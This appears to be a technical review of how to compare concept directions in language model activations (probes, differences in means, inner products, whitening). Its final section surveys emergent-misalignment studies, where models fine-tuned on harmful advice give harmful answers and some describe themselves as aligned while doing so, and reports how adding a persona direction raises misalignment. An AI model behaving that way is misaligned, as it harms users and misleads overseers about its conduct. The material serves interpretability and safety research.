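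Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they used classifiers to find which brain regions respond to a task. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. Probe weights are a filter and the difference in means is a pattern. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter is $(1, -1)$, which subtracts the heartbeat. Both sensors get weights of equal size although the second contains no signal, so a surgeon who relied on the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

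Their second example has two classes that differ only in the first sensor, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$. Because the noise in the two sensors is correlated, the best filter is proportional to $(1, 2)$, which is 63 degrees away from the pattern. A filter can be converted into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the data:

$$\text{pattern} \propto \Sigma_x w.$$

Applied to $(1, 2)$, this gives a multiple of $(1, 0)$, as it should.

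Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the angle between filters and patterns in language models. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning, inserted them into a run in which it had to answer immediately, and used probes to predict which activations would produce the right answer. Across 150 probes in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the patterns computed from the probe weights had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference in means. The filters, which are the probe weights themselves, had median cosines of only 0.30 and 0.23 with the patterns.

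Probe weights also tend to be less reproducible than differences in means. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The median cosine between the two least similar of the five directions was 0.82 to 0.84 for probe weights and 0.99 for differences in means. Any two training sets shared three quarters of their questions, so directions estimated from separate samples would agree less. Said and colleagues used separate halves and found that differences in means were more reproducible than probe weights in all 23 combinations of model, language and token method that they could compare.

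Li and colleagues' six differences in means had a large common component, but the weights of probes trained on the same data were nearly perpendicular, with a mean absolute cosine below 0.06 in every model. They concluded that the six states are structurally independent. Perpendicular weights don't establish this, because the probes' patterns can still be nearly parallel. In the two-coordinate example, probes with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have patterns proportional to $(1, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 1)$, whose cosine is 0.98. Noise in the weights would also push their cosines towards zero. In the smallest model, one of the six probes was 50% accurate, no better than guessing, so its weights would probably have been perpendicular to the others whatever the model represented.

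Which vectors to compare depends on the purpose. The cosine between differences in means is the better measure of whether two concepts change the activations in similar ways. Whether a probe for one concept reacts to another depends on the inner product of the probe's weights with the second concept's difference in means, which neither cosine measures. In the example, $w_a^{\top}m_a = 1$ and $w_a^{\top}m_b = -0.8$, so the second concept lowers the first probe's score 80% as much as the first concept raises it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a cosine weighted by the data's covariance was far better than the plain cosine between weights at predicting whether a truth probe works on another kind of statement.

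Principal component analysis can produce another direction from the same pairs. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which every pair has exactly the same difference. The average equals that difference, but the first principal component is undefined because the differences don't vary around their average. In real data, the first component may describe a way in which the pairs differ from one another, such as topic, instead of what they have in common.

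### Layer and token position

The direction for a single concept can change from one layer to the next, so comparing two concepts at different layers can lower their cosine. Li and colleagues took each probe from the layer where it was most accurate. In Qwen3-14B this was layer 4 for one of the states, layer 6 for others and layer 18 for the expected expertise of the audience. Some of their low cosines may therefore reflect the distance between layers. It is safer to compare two concepts at the same layer and to repeat the comparison at several layers. If the layers have to differ, the cosine between each concept's directions at those two layers shows how much similarity the change of layer removes.

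The token position used to estimate a direction affects what the direction represents and how reliable it is. Said and colleagues obtained more reproducible sentiment directions for English and Hausa from the final token than from an average over all tokens, in every model. Their results for Yoruba were mixed. Averaging also made the directions more likely to reflect length.

Researchers can overstate a direction's reliability if they pick the layer where their own sample agrees best. Said and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer on 10 topics and measuring agreement on the other 15. Agreement still varied widely with how the topics were divided. Over 20 divisions, the half-sample cosine for one English direction had a median of 0.72 and a minimum of 0.47, and for one Yoruba direction it ranged from -0.12 to 0.28. A cosine between two concepts, measured at one selected layer with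 one set of topics, can vary just as much.

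## Would the angle be the same in other coordinates?

An angle between two vectors presupposes an inner product, which is a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The ordinary cosine uses the Euclidean inner product, $a^{\top}b$. Every symmetric matrix $M$ with positive eigenvalues defines another inner product, and with it another cosine:

$$\cos_M(a,b) = \frac{a^{\top}Mb}{\sqrt{a^{\top}Ma}\,\sqrt{b^{\top}Mb}}.$$

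Changing coordinates has the same effect on the cosine as changing the inner product, because transforming every vector $x$ into $Ax$ and taking the ordinary cosine gives the same result as using $M = A^{\top}A$ on the original vectors. If $a$ and $b$ do not lie on one line, a suitable $M$ can give them any cosine between -1 and 1, so the Euclidean value is meaningful only if the model's own coordinates are special in some way.

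### Different coordinates, same predictions

A model's predictions do not make its final coordinates special. To predict the next token, the model multiplies a context vector $\lambda$, the activation that comes out of the last layer, by an output vector $\gamma_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary. It then converts the products into probabilities:

$$P(y) = \frac{\exp(\lambda^{\top}\gamma_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\lambda^{\top}\gamma_{y'})}.$$

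Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the probabilities stay the same under the replacement

$$\gamma_y \to A\gamma_y + \beta, \qquad \lambda \to A^{-\top}\lambda$$

for any invertible matrix $A$ and any constant vector $\beta$. The matrices cancel, because $(A^{-\top}\lambda)^{\top}A\gamma_y = \lambda^{\top}\gamma_y$. The constant adds the same amount to every token's product, which drops out in the division. Training adjusts the vectors only through these probabilities, so the training objective does not favour one choice of $A$ over another.

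Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with two coordinates each: "king" at $(0,0)$, "queen" at $(1,0)$ and "King" at $(0,1)$. The direction from male to female is $(1,0)$, the direction from lower to upper case is $(0,1)$, and the two are perpendicular. For the context vector $(2,1)$ the products are 0, 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 9%, 67% and 24%. Now take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

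"King" moves to $(1,1)$, the other two tokens stay where they were, and the context vector becomes $(2,-1)$. Its dot products with the three tokens are still 0, 2 and 1, but the cosine between the two concept directions is now 0.71. If the top right entry of $A$ were 3, the cosine would be 0.95.

The constant $\beta$ affects cosines between output vectors, but not cosines between their differences. For example, adding $(10,10)$ to all three original vectors makes the cosine between "queen" and "King" 0.995, but doesn't change the predictions or the two concept directions.

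### What normalisation layers fix

Inside the network there is much less freedom. Most current models normalise an activation before a layer reads it. The usual method, RMSNorm, rescales the activation $h$ to a fixed length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. One can move the gains into the weights that come next, which leaves

$$n(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

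Suppose we multiply every residual stream activation $h$ by an invertible matrix $R$ and adjust every weight matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. The reading weights can undo $R$, but the normalisation now divides by $\lVert Rh\rVert$ instead of $\lVert h\rVert$. The model computes the same function only if $\lVert Rh\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$ is the same for every activation. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling keep this ratio constant, and they all preserve cosines. A cosine between two directions in the residual stream is therefore less arbitrary than one between output vectors.

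Older models such as GPT-2 use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. That mean never reaches the later layers, so its value doesn't affect the output. Researchers should subtract the mean of each concept direction's coordinates before computing a cosine.

The gains applied after the last layer affect the angles between output vectors. Doubling one gain and halving the matching coordinate of every output vector leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but it turns the perpendicular vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ into $(0.5,1)$ and $(0.5,-1)$, whose cosine is -0.6. Multiplying the gains into the output vectors before measuring angles removes this ambiguity.

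*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains that attention has its own freedom in the choice of coordinates. Each attention head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and their inner product determines how much information passes between the tokens. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these inner products unchanged, just as it does for context and output vectors. This has no effect on the residual stream, but it can change the cosines between keys. Rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, reduce this freedom but don't remove it. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses the cosines between keys to decide which tokens to discard, so it could discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function.

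Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the transformations that leave them unchanged. The table gives those that bear on comparing directions.

| Transformation | Measurements it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix | Number of dimensions two subspaces share, whether one contains the other, canonical correlations |
| Rotation, reflection and uniform scaling | Cosines, principal angles, participation ratio |
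| Rotation and reflection only | Lengths, steering strength |

A principal angle of zero stays zero under any change of coordinates, because it means the two subspaces share a direction, but an angle of 90 degrees can change.

A difference in means and a probe also transform differently under a change of coordinates. When activations change from $x$ to $Ax$, a difference in means $v$ becomes $Av$, while probe weights $w$ become $A^{-\top}w$. The cosine between $w$ and $v$ generally changes, but the product $w^{\top}v$, which determines how adding $v$ to an activation changes the probe's output, stays the same.

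Yao and colleagues accept that the angles measured in one set of trained weights are facts about those weights, but they argue that anyone who attributes an angle to more than a single training run has to show that it recurs in other runs.

The normalisation argument also does not show whether the Euclidean angle measures anything the model uses. Suppose two concept directions are $(1,0,2)$ and $(0,1,2)$, and the later layers give the third coordinate almost no weight. The cosine is 0.8, but the parts that mainly influence later computation, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, are perpendicular.

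### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch propose choosing an inner product that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary separately. Language and gender can vary separately because all four combinations exist, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian can't vary separately, because no word can undergo both. They call an inner product that meets this requirement a causal inner product.

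Finding one directly would take thousands of concepts with known directions. To avoid this, Park and colleagues make an assumption about a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, with every token equally likely: its value on one concept reveals almost nothing about its value on a separable one. Learning that a random token is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Let $a$ and $b$ be the output directions of two separable concepts and $C$ the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The theory measures the concepts in a token by $(Ma)^{\top}\gamma$ and $(Mb)^{\top}\gamma$, so the two requirements are

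$$a^{\top}Mb = 0 \quad\text{(perpendicular)}, \qquad a^{\top}MCMb = 0 \quad\text{(uncorrelated)}.$$

With $M = C^{-1}$, the second expression reduces to the first, so one condition covers both. Other choices of $M$ are possible because the theory leaves $d$ numbers undetermined, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing them beyond simplicity.

Using $C^{-1}$ is equivalent to whitening the output vectors and then taking ordinary cosines:

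$$g_y = C^{-1/2}(\gamma_y - \bar\gamma),$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the average output vector. Whitening stretches the directions in which the output vectors vary little and shrinks those in which they vary a lot, until the variance is 1 in every direction.

The result does not depend on the coordinates. After a transformation by $A$, the covariance is $ACA^{\top}$, and

$$(Aa)^{\top}(ACA^{\top})^{-1}(Ab) = a^{\top}C^{-1}b.$$

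For example, if "Queen" is added to the small vocabulary at $(1,1)$, the four tokens form a square, $C$ is a multiple of the identity, and the causal cosine between the gender and capitalisation directions is 0. It is still 0 after the transformation that raised the Euclidean cosine to 0.71. But the causal cosine does depend on the vocabulary. Without "Queen", no token is both female and capitalised, and the causal cosine is 0.5 in both coordinate systems.

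Park and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, such as verb endings, plurals, gender and pairs of languages. They estimated each direction as the average difference over 4 to 63 word pairs. Most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product and, to the researchers' surprise, under the Euclidean one too. One exception was the direction from frequent to infrequent words, which had high Euclidean cosines with many unrelated concepts. Whitening reduced these cosines. In Gemma-2B, only the causal cosines reflected meaning, possibly because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output, which may give their origin a meaning.

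The largest causal cosines fell within groups of related concepts, such as verb forms and language pairs. A shared baseline explains part of this pattern. English-to-French and French-to-German both contain the average French vector, with opposite signs, which alone can produce a cosine of -0.5. English-to-French and German-to-Spanish share no language and were nearly perpendicular.

### Random words also give perpendicular directions

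*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* extended the approach from contrasts to categories such as "animal". It estimated vectors in Gemma and LLaMA-3 for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a hierarchical database of words. The theory represents a set of categories as the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. It also predicts that the vector for a broad category is perpendicular to the difference between that vector and the vector for a narrower category inside it.

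*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* tested whether these patterns require meaningful concepts. Using the same code, it replaced the animal categories with emotions and then with nonsense categories, each a list of unrelated objects. The perpendicular directions and the polytopes appeared in every case. Joy was perpendicular to sadness, although one might expect opposites to have a negative cosine. The patterns also appeared when random vectors replaced Gemma's output vectors.

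Whitening and high dimension together explain these results. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would then satisfy the theory's equations exactly. Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so the equations hold only approximately, with deviations of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.022 for Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions. The polytopes are no more informative, because a few points in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always form the corners of one. Any one point is very unlikely to meet all the conditions for falling inside the shape formed by the others.

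The causal inner product is still useful despite this objection. Whitening gives the output vectors equal variance in every direction, so their participation ratio equals the width. Directions computed from random groups of tokens should then closely follow the uniform null, which makes large cosines stand out more clearly than they would without whitening.

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept that whitening can produce near-perpendicular directions by itself, and look instead at which pairs deviate from perpendicular. They compared all 28 contrasts between eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The deviations followed known relationships between the languages, a pattern that random vectors would not reproduce.

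This answers only part of the objection. Of the 378 pairs of contrasts, 168 share a language, so we should expect large cosines among them. The other 210 pairs are a better test of whether similar languages have similar representations. Almost any four points form a tetrahedron, so Marinov and colleagues' finding that the four languages of a family form one is less informative than their finding that closely related languages lie nearer to each other within it.

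The method has a narrower scope than most research on concept directions. It defines a concept by pairs of single tokens, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* notes that truthfulness and sycophancy have no obvious pairs. The same is true of refusal and misalignment. Researchers also usually extract such directions from the middle layers, which Park and colleagues leave to future work.

### Perpendicular directions with correlated readings

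The reading of a direction $a$ on an activation $h$ is the projection $a^{\top}h$. Two directions can be perpendicular even though their readings rise and fall together. If the activations have covariance $S$, the correlation between the readings is

$$\mathrm{corr}(a^{\top}h,\, b^{\top}h) = \frac{a^{\top}Sb}{\sqrt{a^{\top}Sa\;\, b^{\top}Sb}}.$$

This equals the cosine only if the activations vary equally in all directions. Suppose instead that the variance is 9 along the diagonal $(1,1)$ and 1 along $(1,-1)$, so that

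$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, but their readings have a correlation of 0.8 because both reflect the variation along the diagonal. Conversely, the readings of $(1,0)$ and $(4,-5)$ are uncorrelated even though the directions have a cosine of 0.62.

When one principal component has much more variance than the others, two perpendicular directions can have strongly correlated readings even if each lies only slightly along that component. Take a model of width 4,096 in which the first principal component has variance 1,000 and each of the others has variance 1, so the first accounts for 20% of the total variance. If two perpendicular directions each have 1% of their squared length along this component, their readings have a correlation of 0.91. Delisle and Tan measured the first component's share of the variance in middle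 layers, and it was mostly far above 20%.

The cosine measures the immediate side effect of steering, while the correlation measures whether the two readings tend to rise on the same texts. A toxicity direction and a refusal direction could be perpendicular and still have high readings on the same prompts, because models often refuse requests for toxic text. The correlation therefore depends on the choice of texts, and it could disappear in a collection with many non-toxic texts that contain a refusal and many toxic texts that don't.

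For ideal probes, the correlation has a second interpretation. Their weights are $S^{-1}m_a$ and $S^{-1}m_b$, where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the differences in means and $S$ is the covariance within the classes. Substituting these into the formula gives

$$\frac{m_a^{\top}S^{-1}m_b}{\sqrt{m_a^{\top}S^{-1}m_a\;\, m_b^{\top}S^{-1}m_b}},$$

which is the cosine between the differences in means after whitening. It is the causal cosine with activations in place of output vectors, and it is the same in all coordinates. This suggests why the covariance-weighted cosine in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* was the better predictor.

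The same algebra affects one of Park and colleagues' checks. They plotted the readings for gender against those for English-to-French over LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens and found no correlation, whereas the readings for two verb endings were correlated. With $M = C^{-1}$, the covariance of two sets of readings equals the causal inner product of their directions, so the plots are not independent evidence for the cosines.

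For subspaces, the counterpart of the correlation is the list of canonical correlations. The first is the highest correlation between any reading from one subspace and any reading from the other. Each later one is the highest among readings uncorrelated with those already chosen. If the activations vary equally in all directions, the canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles. Reporting both the canonical correlations and the principal angles shows whether two subspaces overlap, whether their readings vary together, or both. The popular method SVCCA first reduces the activations to their top principal components, but this step is best avoided because, as Yao and colleagues note, it makes the result depend on the coordinates.

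### Why training may favour Euclidean angles

Euclidean cosines worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, which is puzzling if the training objective doesn't favour any coordinates. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) traces this to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps. In the paper's simplified model of language, every token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context settles some of these concepts while leaving others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.

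Let $\Delta\gamma_i$ be the difference between two output vectors that differ only in concept $i$. The log-odds that the model assigns to concept $i$ are then $\lambda^{\top}\Delta\gamma_i$. If concept $j$ is unrelated to $i$, settling $j$ should not change these odds, so the resulting change in the context vector, $\Delta\lambda_j$, must satisfy

$$\Delta\lambda_j^{\top}\Delta\gamma_i = 0.$$

This equation holds in any coordinates, because $A$ cancels, but it relates a context direction to an output direction. For two output directions to be perpendicular, each concept's context direction also has to be parallel to its output direction, which is true only in some coordinates. Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces this alignment in a simplified part of the training problem. In their simulations with three to seven concepts, the cosine between a concept's context and output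 directions averaged at least 0.97. The alignment in LLaMA-2-7B was much weaker, but context directions for a change of language still resembled the matching output directions more than other output directions.

The theory gives a reason for unrelated concepts to be perpendicular, but related concepts can be perpendicular too. Given enough dimensions, the simulated models learned nearly perpendicular directions even for concepts that depended on each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training makes the vectors very long, because a concept's context and output directions need a large inner product. The inner products between different concepts stay moderate, so dividing them by the vectors' lengths gives cosines near zero. Refusal and toxicity could therefore have a low cosine and still have a strong statistical link.

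### Cosines within a single feature

Cosines may have a clearer meaning when they compare values of one feature, such as different years. In the theory of Modell and colleagues, a feature is a set of values with distances between them, and the model represents these values as points on a curve or surface, called a manifold. The main assumption is that for nearby values $z$ and $z'$ at distance $\delta$, the cosine between their unit vectors is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance, $g(\delta^2)$. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so for small $\delta$,

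$$\lVert v(z) - v(z')\rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(\delta^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,\delta^2.$$

Adding up many small steps shows that lengths along the manifold are proportional to distances between the values, whatever the form of $g$. The straight-line angle between distant values need not be proportional to the distance between them, because the curve may bend back towards itself.

Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, using a sparse autoencoder to isolate the representation of the year. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with recent years further apart. Distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with the distance between years on a logarithmic scale, counting back from the model's release in 2019. For dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, the correlation was 0.97, though the cosines between distant dates didn't follow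 the calendar. The evidence for colours was weaker. For both dates and colours, the pattern appeared only after the embeddings were projected onto a few dimensions, and the discarded dimensions also contained structure.

The theory could apply to degrees of one trait, such as mild and severe toxicity, if they form a continuous scale. It gives no meaning to the angle between separate features such as toxicity and refusal.

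### Angles that change with the context

A more direct way to choose an inner product is to ask how much a step changes the model's predictions. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a small step $\delta$ from the context vector $\lambda$,

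$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\lambda \,\Vert\, P_{\lambda+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}C_\lambda\,\delta,$$

where $C_\lambda$ is the covariance of the output vectors when each token counts in proportion to its probability in that context. Using $C_\lambda$ as the matrix $M$ gives a cosine between two steps that is the same in all coordinates but differs from one context to another. If all tokens are equally likely, $C_\lambda$ equals the matrix $C$ behind the causal inner product.

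In the small vocabulary with all four tokens, the steps $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, towards "female" and "capitalised", have a cosine of zero in every context. Without "Queen", the cosine varies with the context, from -0.12 for the context vector $(-2,-2)$ to -0.5 for $(0,0)$ and -0.80 for $(2,1)$. It is negative because a higher probability for "queen" leaves less for "King", and vice versa. It is closest to -1 when the two together have most of the probability.

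This geometry also leads to a different way of steering. A probe's weights belong with the output vectors, so adding them directly to a context vector mixes two kinds of object that transform differently. Park, Nief and colleagues instead take small steps $\delta$ that solve

$$C_\lambda\,\delta = \varepsilon w,$$

where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, and recompute $C_\lambda$ after each step. They prove that this path, which they call dual steering, reaches any given probe score with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original predictions. In one test, they used Gemma-3-4B and a sentence that ended in "to build and", and steered from plain verbs towards third-person forms. Adding the probe's weights directly moved much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way. Dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to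 "maintains" and "operates".

When the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, $C_\lambda$ depends almost entirely on those tokens. If they are "father" and "uncle", steps that would raise the probability of "mother" can have almost no immediate effect on the predictions, and the equation may have no solution. Park, Nief and colleagues avoid this by adding a small multiple of the identity to $C_\lambda$, which brings back some dependence on the coordinates.

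The results apply directly only to the vectors that enter the softmax. In principle, one can extend the measure to a middle layer using the derivative $J$ of the final context vector with respect to that layer's activation, which gives $M = J^{\top}C_\lambda J$. This matrix changes with every prompt, so a refusal direction and a persona direction would have a distribution of angles across prompts rather than a single angle.

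## Do models fine-tuned on different harmful data share a misalignment direction?

Models fine-tuned on similar kinds of harmful advice tend to have similar misalignment directions, with cosines of roughly 0.65 to 0.85. This similarity can disappear when the training data differ in format or style, for example when one model is fine-tuned on bad medical advice and another on insecure code. The evidence supports a component shared by some fine-tuned models, but not a single direction behind all emergent misalignment.

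The dispute began in 2025, when Soligo and colleagues reported cosines mostly above 0.8 between directions from models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* describes and challenges that result. Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "direction" for different things, and agreement on one doesn't imply agreement on the others. Some compare a fine-tuned model's harmful answers with its harmless ones. Others measure how far fine-tuning moved the original model's activations, and still others look for a reckless persona in a model not fine-tuned on harmful data.

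### Six fine-tunes of one model

Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct separately on insecure code and on bad financial, medical, extreme-sports, legal and security advice. They asked each model 350 questions on topics such as stereotypes and dangerous activities, and GPT-4o mini rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmful-behaviour direction is the average activation over answers rated 3 or more, minus the average over the rest. For the self-assessment direction, they asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as harmful to harmless. This direction is the average activation for misaligned self-ratings minus the average for aligned ones.

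The models fell into two groups when given descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system. The financial, medical and sports models identified with the misaligned system in at least 96% of trials. The insecure-code, legal and security models identified with the aligned one every time, although they also gave many harmful answers.

The harmful-behaviour directions don't divide the same way. Cosines were 0.65 to 0.81 among the financial, medical and sports models, and 0.81 between the legal and security models. But the medical model's cosines with the legal and security models were 0.70 to 0.72, about as high as those within its own group. Cosines between the self-assessment directions varied more, from 0.89 for the legal and security models to 0.13 for the financial and insecure-code models.

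Weckauff and colleagues report no null distribution for these cosines. At this model's width of 5,120, even a cosine of 0.13 is nine standard deviations from zero under the uniform null, but a matched null would probably be much wider. If the participation ratio were 10, a cosine of 0.65 would be only two standard deviations from zero. Taking the harmful and harmless answers from different questions could also raise the cosines. If all six models give harmful answers to questions about stereotypes, all six directions partly represent the topic of stereotypes. Comparing harmful and harmless answers to the same question would remove this effect.

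Weckauff and colleagues explained the mismatch between behaviour and self-description by noting that the two kinds of direction are nearly perpendicular within each model. However, the directions were just as close to perpendicular in the models whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour, so the angle can't explain the difference between the groups. The directions also come from different tasks, one with full answers and the other with ratings and labels, which could lower the cosine by itself.

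### Why probes transfer despite low cosines

Weckauff and colleagues also trained a logistic probe on each model and tested it on the other five. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Harmful-behaviour probes performed above chance in all 30 transfers, with the best results in layers 32 to 48. Self-assessment probes transferred even better, although the cosines between their directions were as low as 0.13.

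This is possible because a probe can rely on one consistent difference between the two sets of examples, while the cosine between differences in means counts every difference. Suppose two models have the differences in means

$$m_1 = (1,\; 2.6,\; 0), \qquad m_2 = (1,\; 0,\; 2.6).$$

Their cosine is $1/7.76$, or 0.13. Now let the noise within each class have variance 0.04 in the first coordinate and 9 in the other two. The ideal probe for the first model has weights

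$$w_1 = \Sigma^{-1}m_1 = (25,\; 0.29,\; 0),$$

so it relies almost entirely on the first coordinate, which both models share. In the second model, the average scores of the two classes differ by $w_1^{\top}m_2 = 25$, and the standard deviation within each class is 5.1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{25}{\sqrt{2}\times 5.1}\right) > 0.999,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probe transfers almost perfectly even though the differences in means are nearly perpendicular.

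The self-assessment results may reflect only the wording of the models' answers. The researchers averaged activations over the model's response, which for these tasks could be just a label or a number. A probe that only detects the word "misaligned" would then work on every model. Consistent with this, the AUC within each model was above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards and hardly varied between models or layers.

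Transfer could also succeed because of information the models shared before fine-tuning, since all six started from the same weights. Training a probe on the original model and testing it on the fine-tuned models would help show whether fine-tuning created the shared information.

### A persona subspace that precedes fine-tuning

Nadaf, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a common structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral instruction. It then processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as cautious. Because the answer's tokens were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the instructions.

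Nadaf did this for 12 prompts in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Averaging the differences over the answer's tokens at each of 24 layers gave 288 vectors per domain, which a singular value decomposition reduced to a four-dimensional subspace. The overlap score between domains ranged from 0.479 to 0.545 across the six pairs and averaged 0.513, which is 657 times the uniform null of 0.00078.

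That factor of 657 is large mostly because the uniform null is a weak baseline. Nadaf applied the same procedure to contrasts in writing style, such as formal and casual, and in topic. The overlap score between domains was 0.801 for the style subspaces and 0.455 for the topic subspaces. These controls suggest that the procedure itself produces scores of this size, perhaps because the instructions are similar in every domain. The persona score of 0.513 was higher than the topic score in a permutation test, but only by 0.058.

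Nadaf also combined the four persona subspaces into an eight-dimensional core, which captured 89% to 94% of each domain's subspace. Some of this overlap is guaranteed because the core is built from those same subspaces. Even if the four subspaces were mutually perpendicular, the core would contain eight of their 16 dimensions and so capture half of each subspace on average.

### Is the persona just a writing style?

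A high overlap between domains can't show whether the persona differs from style. A formal tone is much the same in medicine and in code, so style subspaces would also overlap strongly across domains. Nadaf therefore used a containment test, which measures the overlap between the persona core and the style core. The score was 0.182, against a uniform null of 0.0016. The two cores are related, but by this measure 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core. The corresponding score for topic was 0.097. Before the test, Nadaf had set two conditions for treating the persona as a separate object: a containment below 0.30, and an overlap between persona domains more than twice the containment. The results met both conditions, since the overlap between persona domains was 0.513, or 2.8 times the containment.

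The 82% figure weights all eight dimensions equally. The squared cosines sum to 1.46 (0.182 × 8), and Nadaf reports that only one or two of the eight cosines are sizeable, so the cores could share one entire direction. Nadaf's figures for the effective rank of the persona differences imply that the strongest direction in each domain held 43% to 50% of their squared length. If that is the direction shared with style, then style accounts for much more than 18% of what changes when the model is told that the writer is reckless. Projecting the original difference vectors onto the style core would show whether it does.

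### Do different fine-tunes shift activations the same way?

Nadaf next examined three published fine-tunes of the same model, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. He measured how each fine-tune had shifted the activations, removed a component common to the shifts, and computed how well the remainders agreed. Agreement averaged 0.90 and was between 0.84 and 0.94 at every layer measured.

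To estimate the chance level, Nadaf ran the whole calculation on random adapters matched to the real ones, which gave 0.11. The chance level for random directions at this width, 0.014, doesn't apply here because removing a common component from only three vectors leaves the remainders correlated. Without the removal step, the random adapters gave 0.16. The real fine-tunes gave 0.90 with or without it.

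This is a better null than the uniform one, but random adapters are untrained. Fine-tunes on harmless advice would be a more demanding comparison, since any training on short, confident answers to personal questions might shift the activations similarly. In another experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad data from four domains and, separately, on a benign mixture of the same size and spread, then measured how much each raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The increase was 128 for the bad data and 115 for the benign data, yet the model trained on bad data gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time and the other only 1.0%. Most of the increase in log-probability therefore had little to do with misalignment, and the same could be true of the shifts that agree at 0.90.

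Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found signs of a general shift. They compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. The changes on training prompts were moderately to highly similar to the changes on unrelated evaluation prompts. They also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Broad misalignment was greater after training on the most downvoted answers than on the most upvoted ones, but the upvoted answers also produced some.

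### Testing the persona subspace by intervention

Interventions provide evidence that the persona subspace plays a causal role. Nadaf extracted a version of it at layers 18, 24 and 30 before fine-tuning. Removing it from the activations throughout training eliminated broad misalignment, while removing a random subspace of equal rank left the rate at 27.5%, compared with 27.7% without intervention. Adding the persona subspace's leading direction to the original model raised misalignment with each increase in dose, up to 45.4%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

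Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning was much less effective. It eliminated about 36% of the misalignment, so the fine-tuned model may have other ways of producing misaligned answers. Keeping the weight updates from using the subspace barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with this constraint and 26.7% without it.

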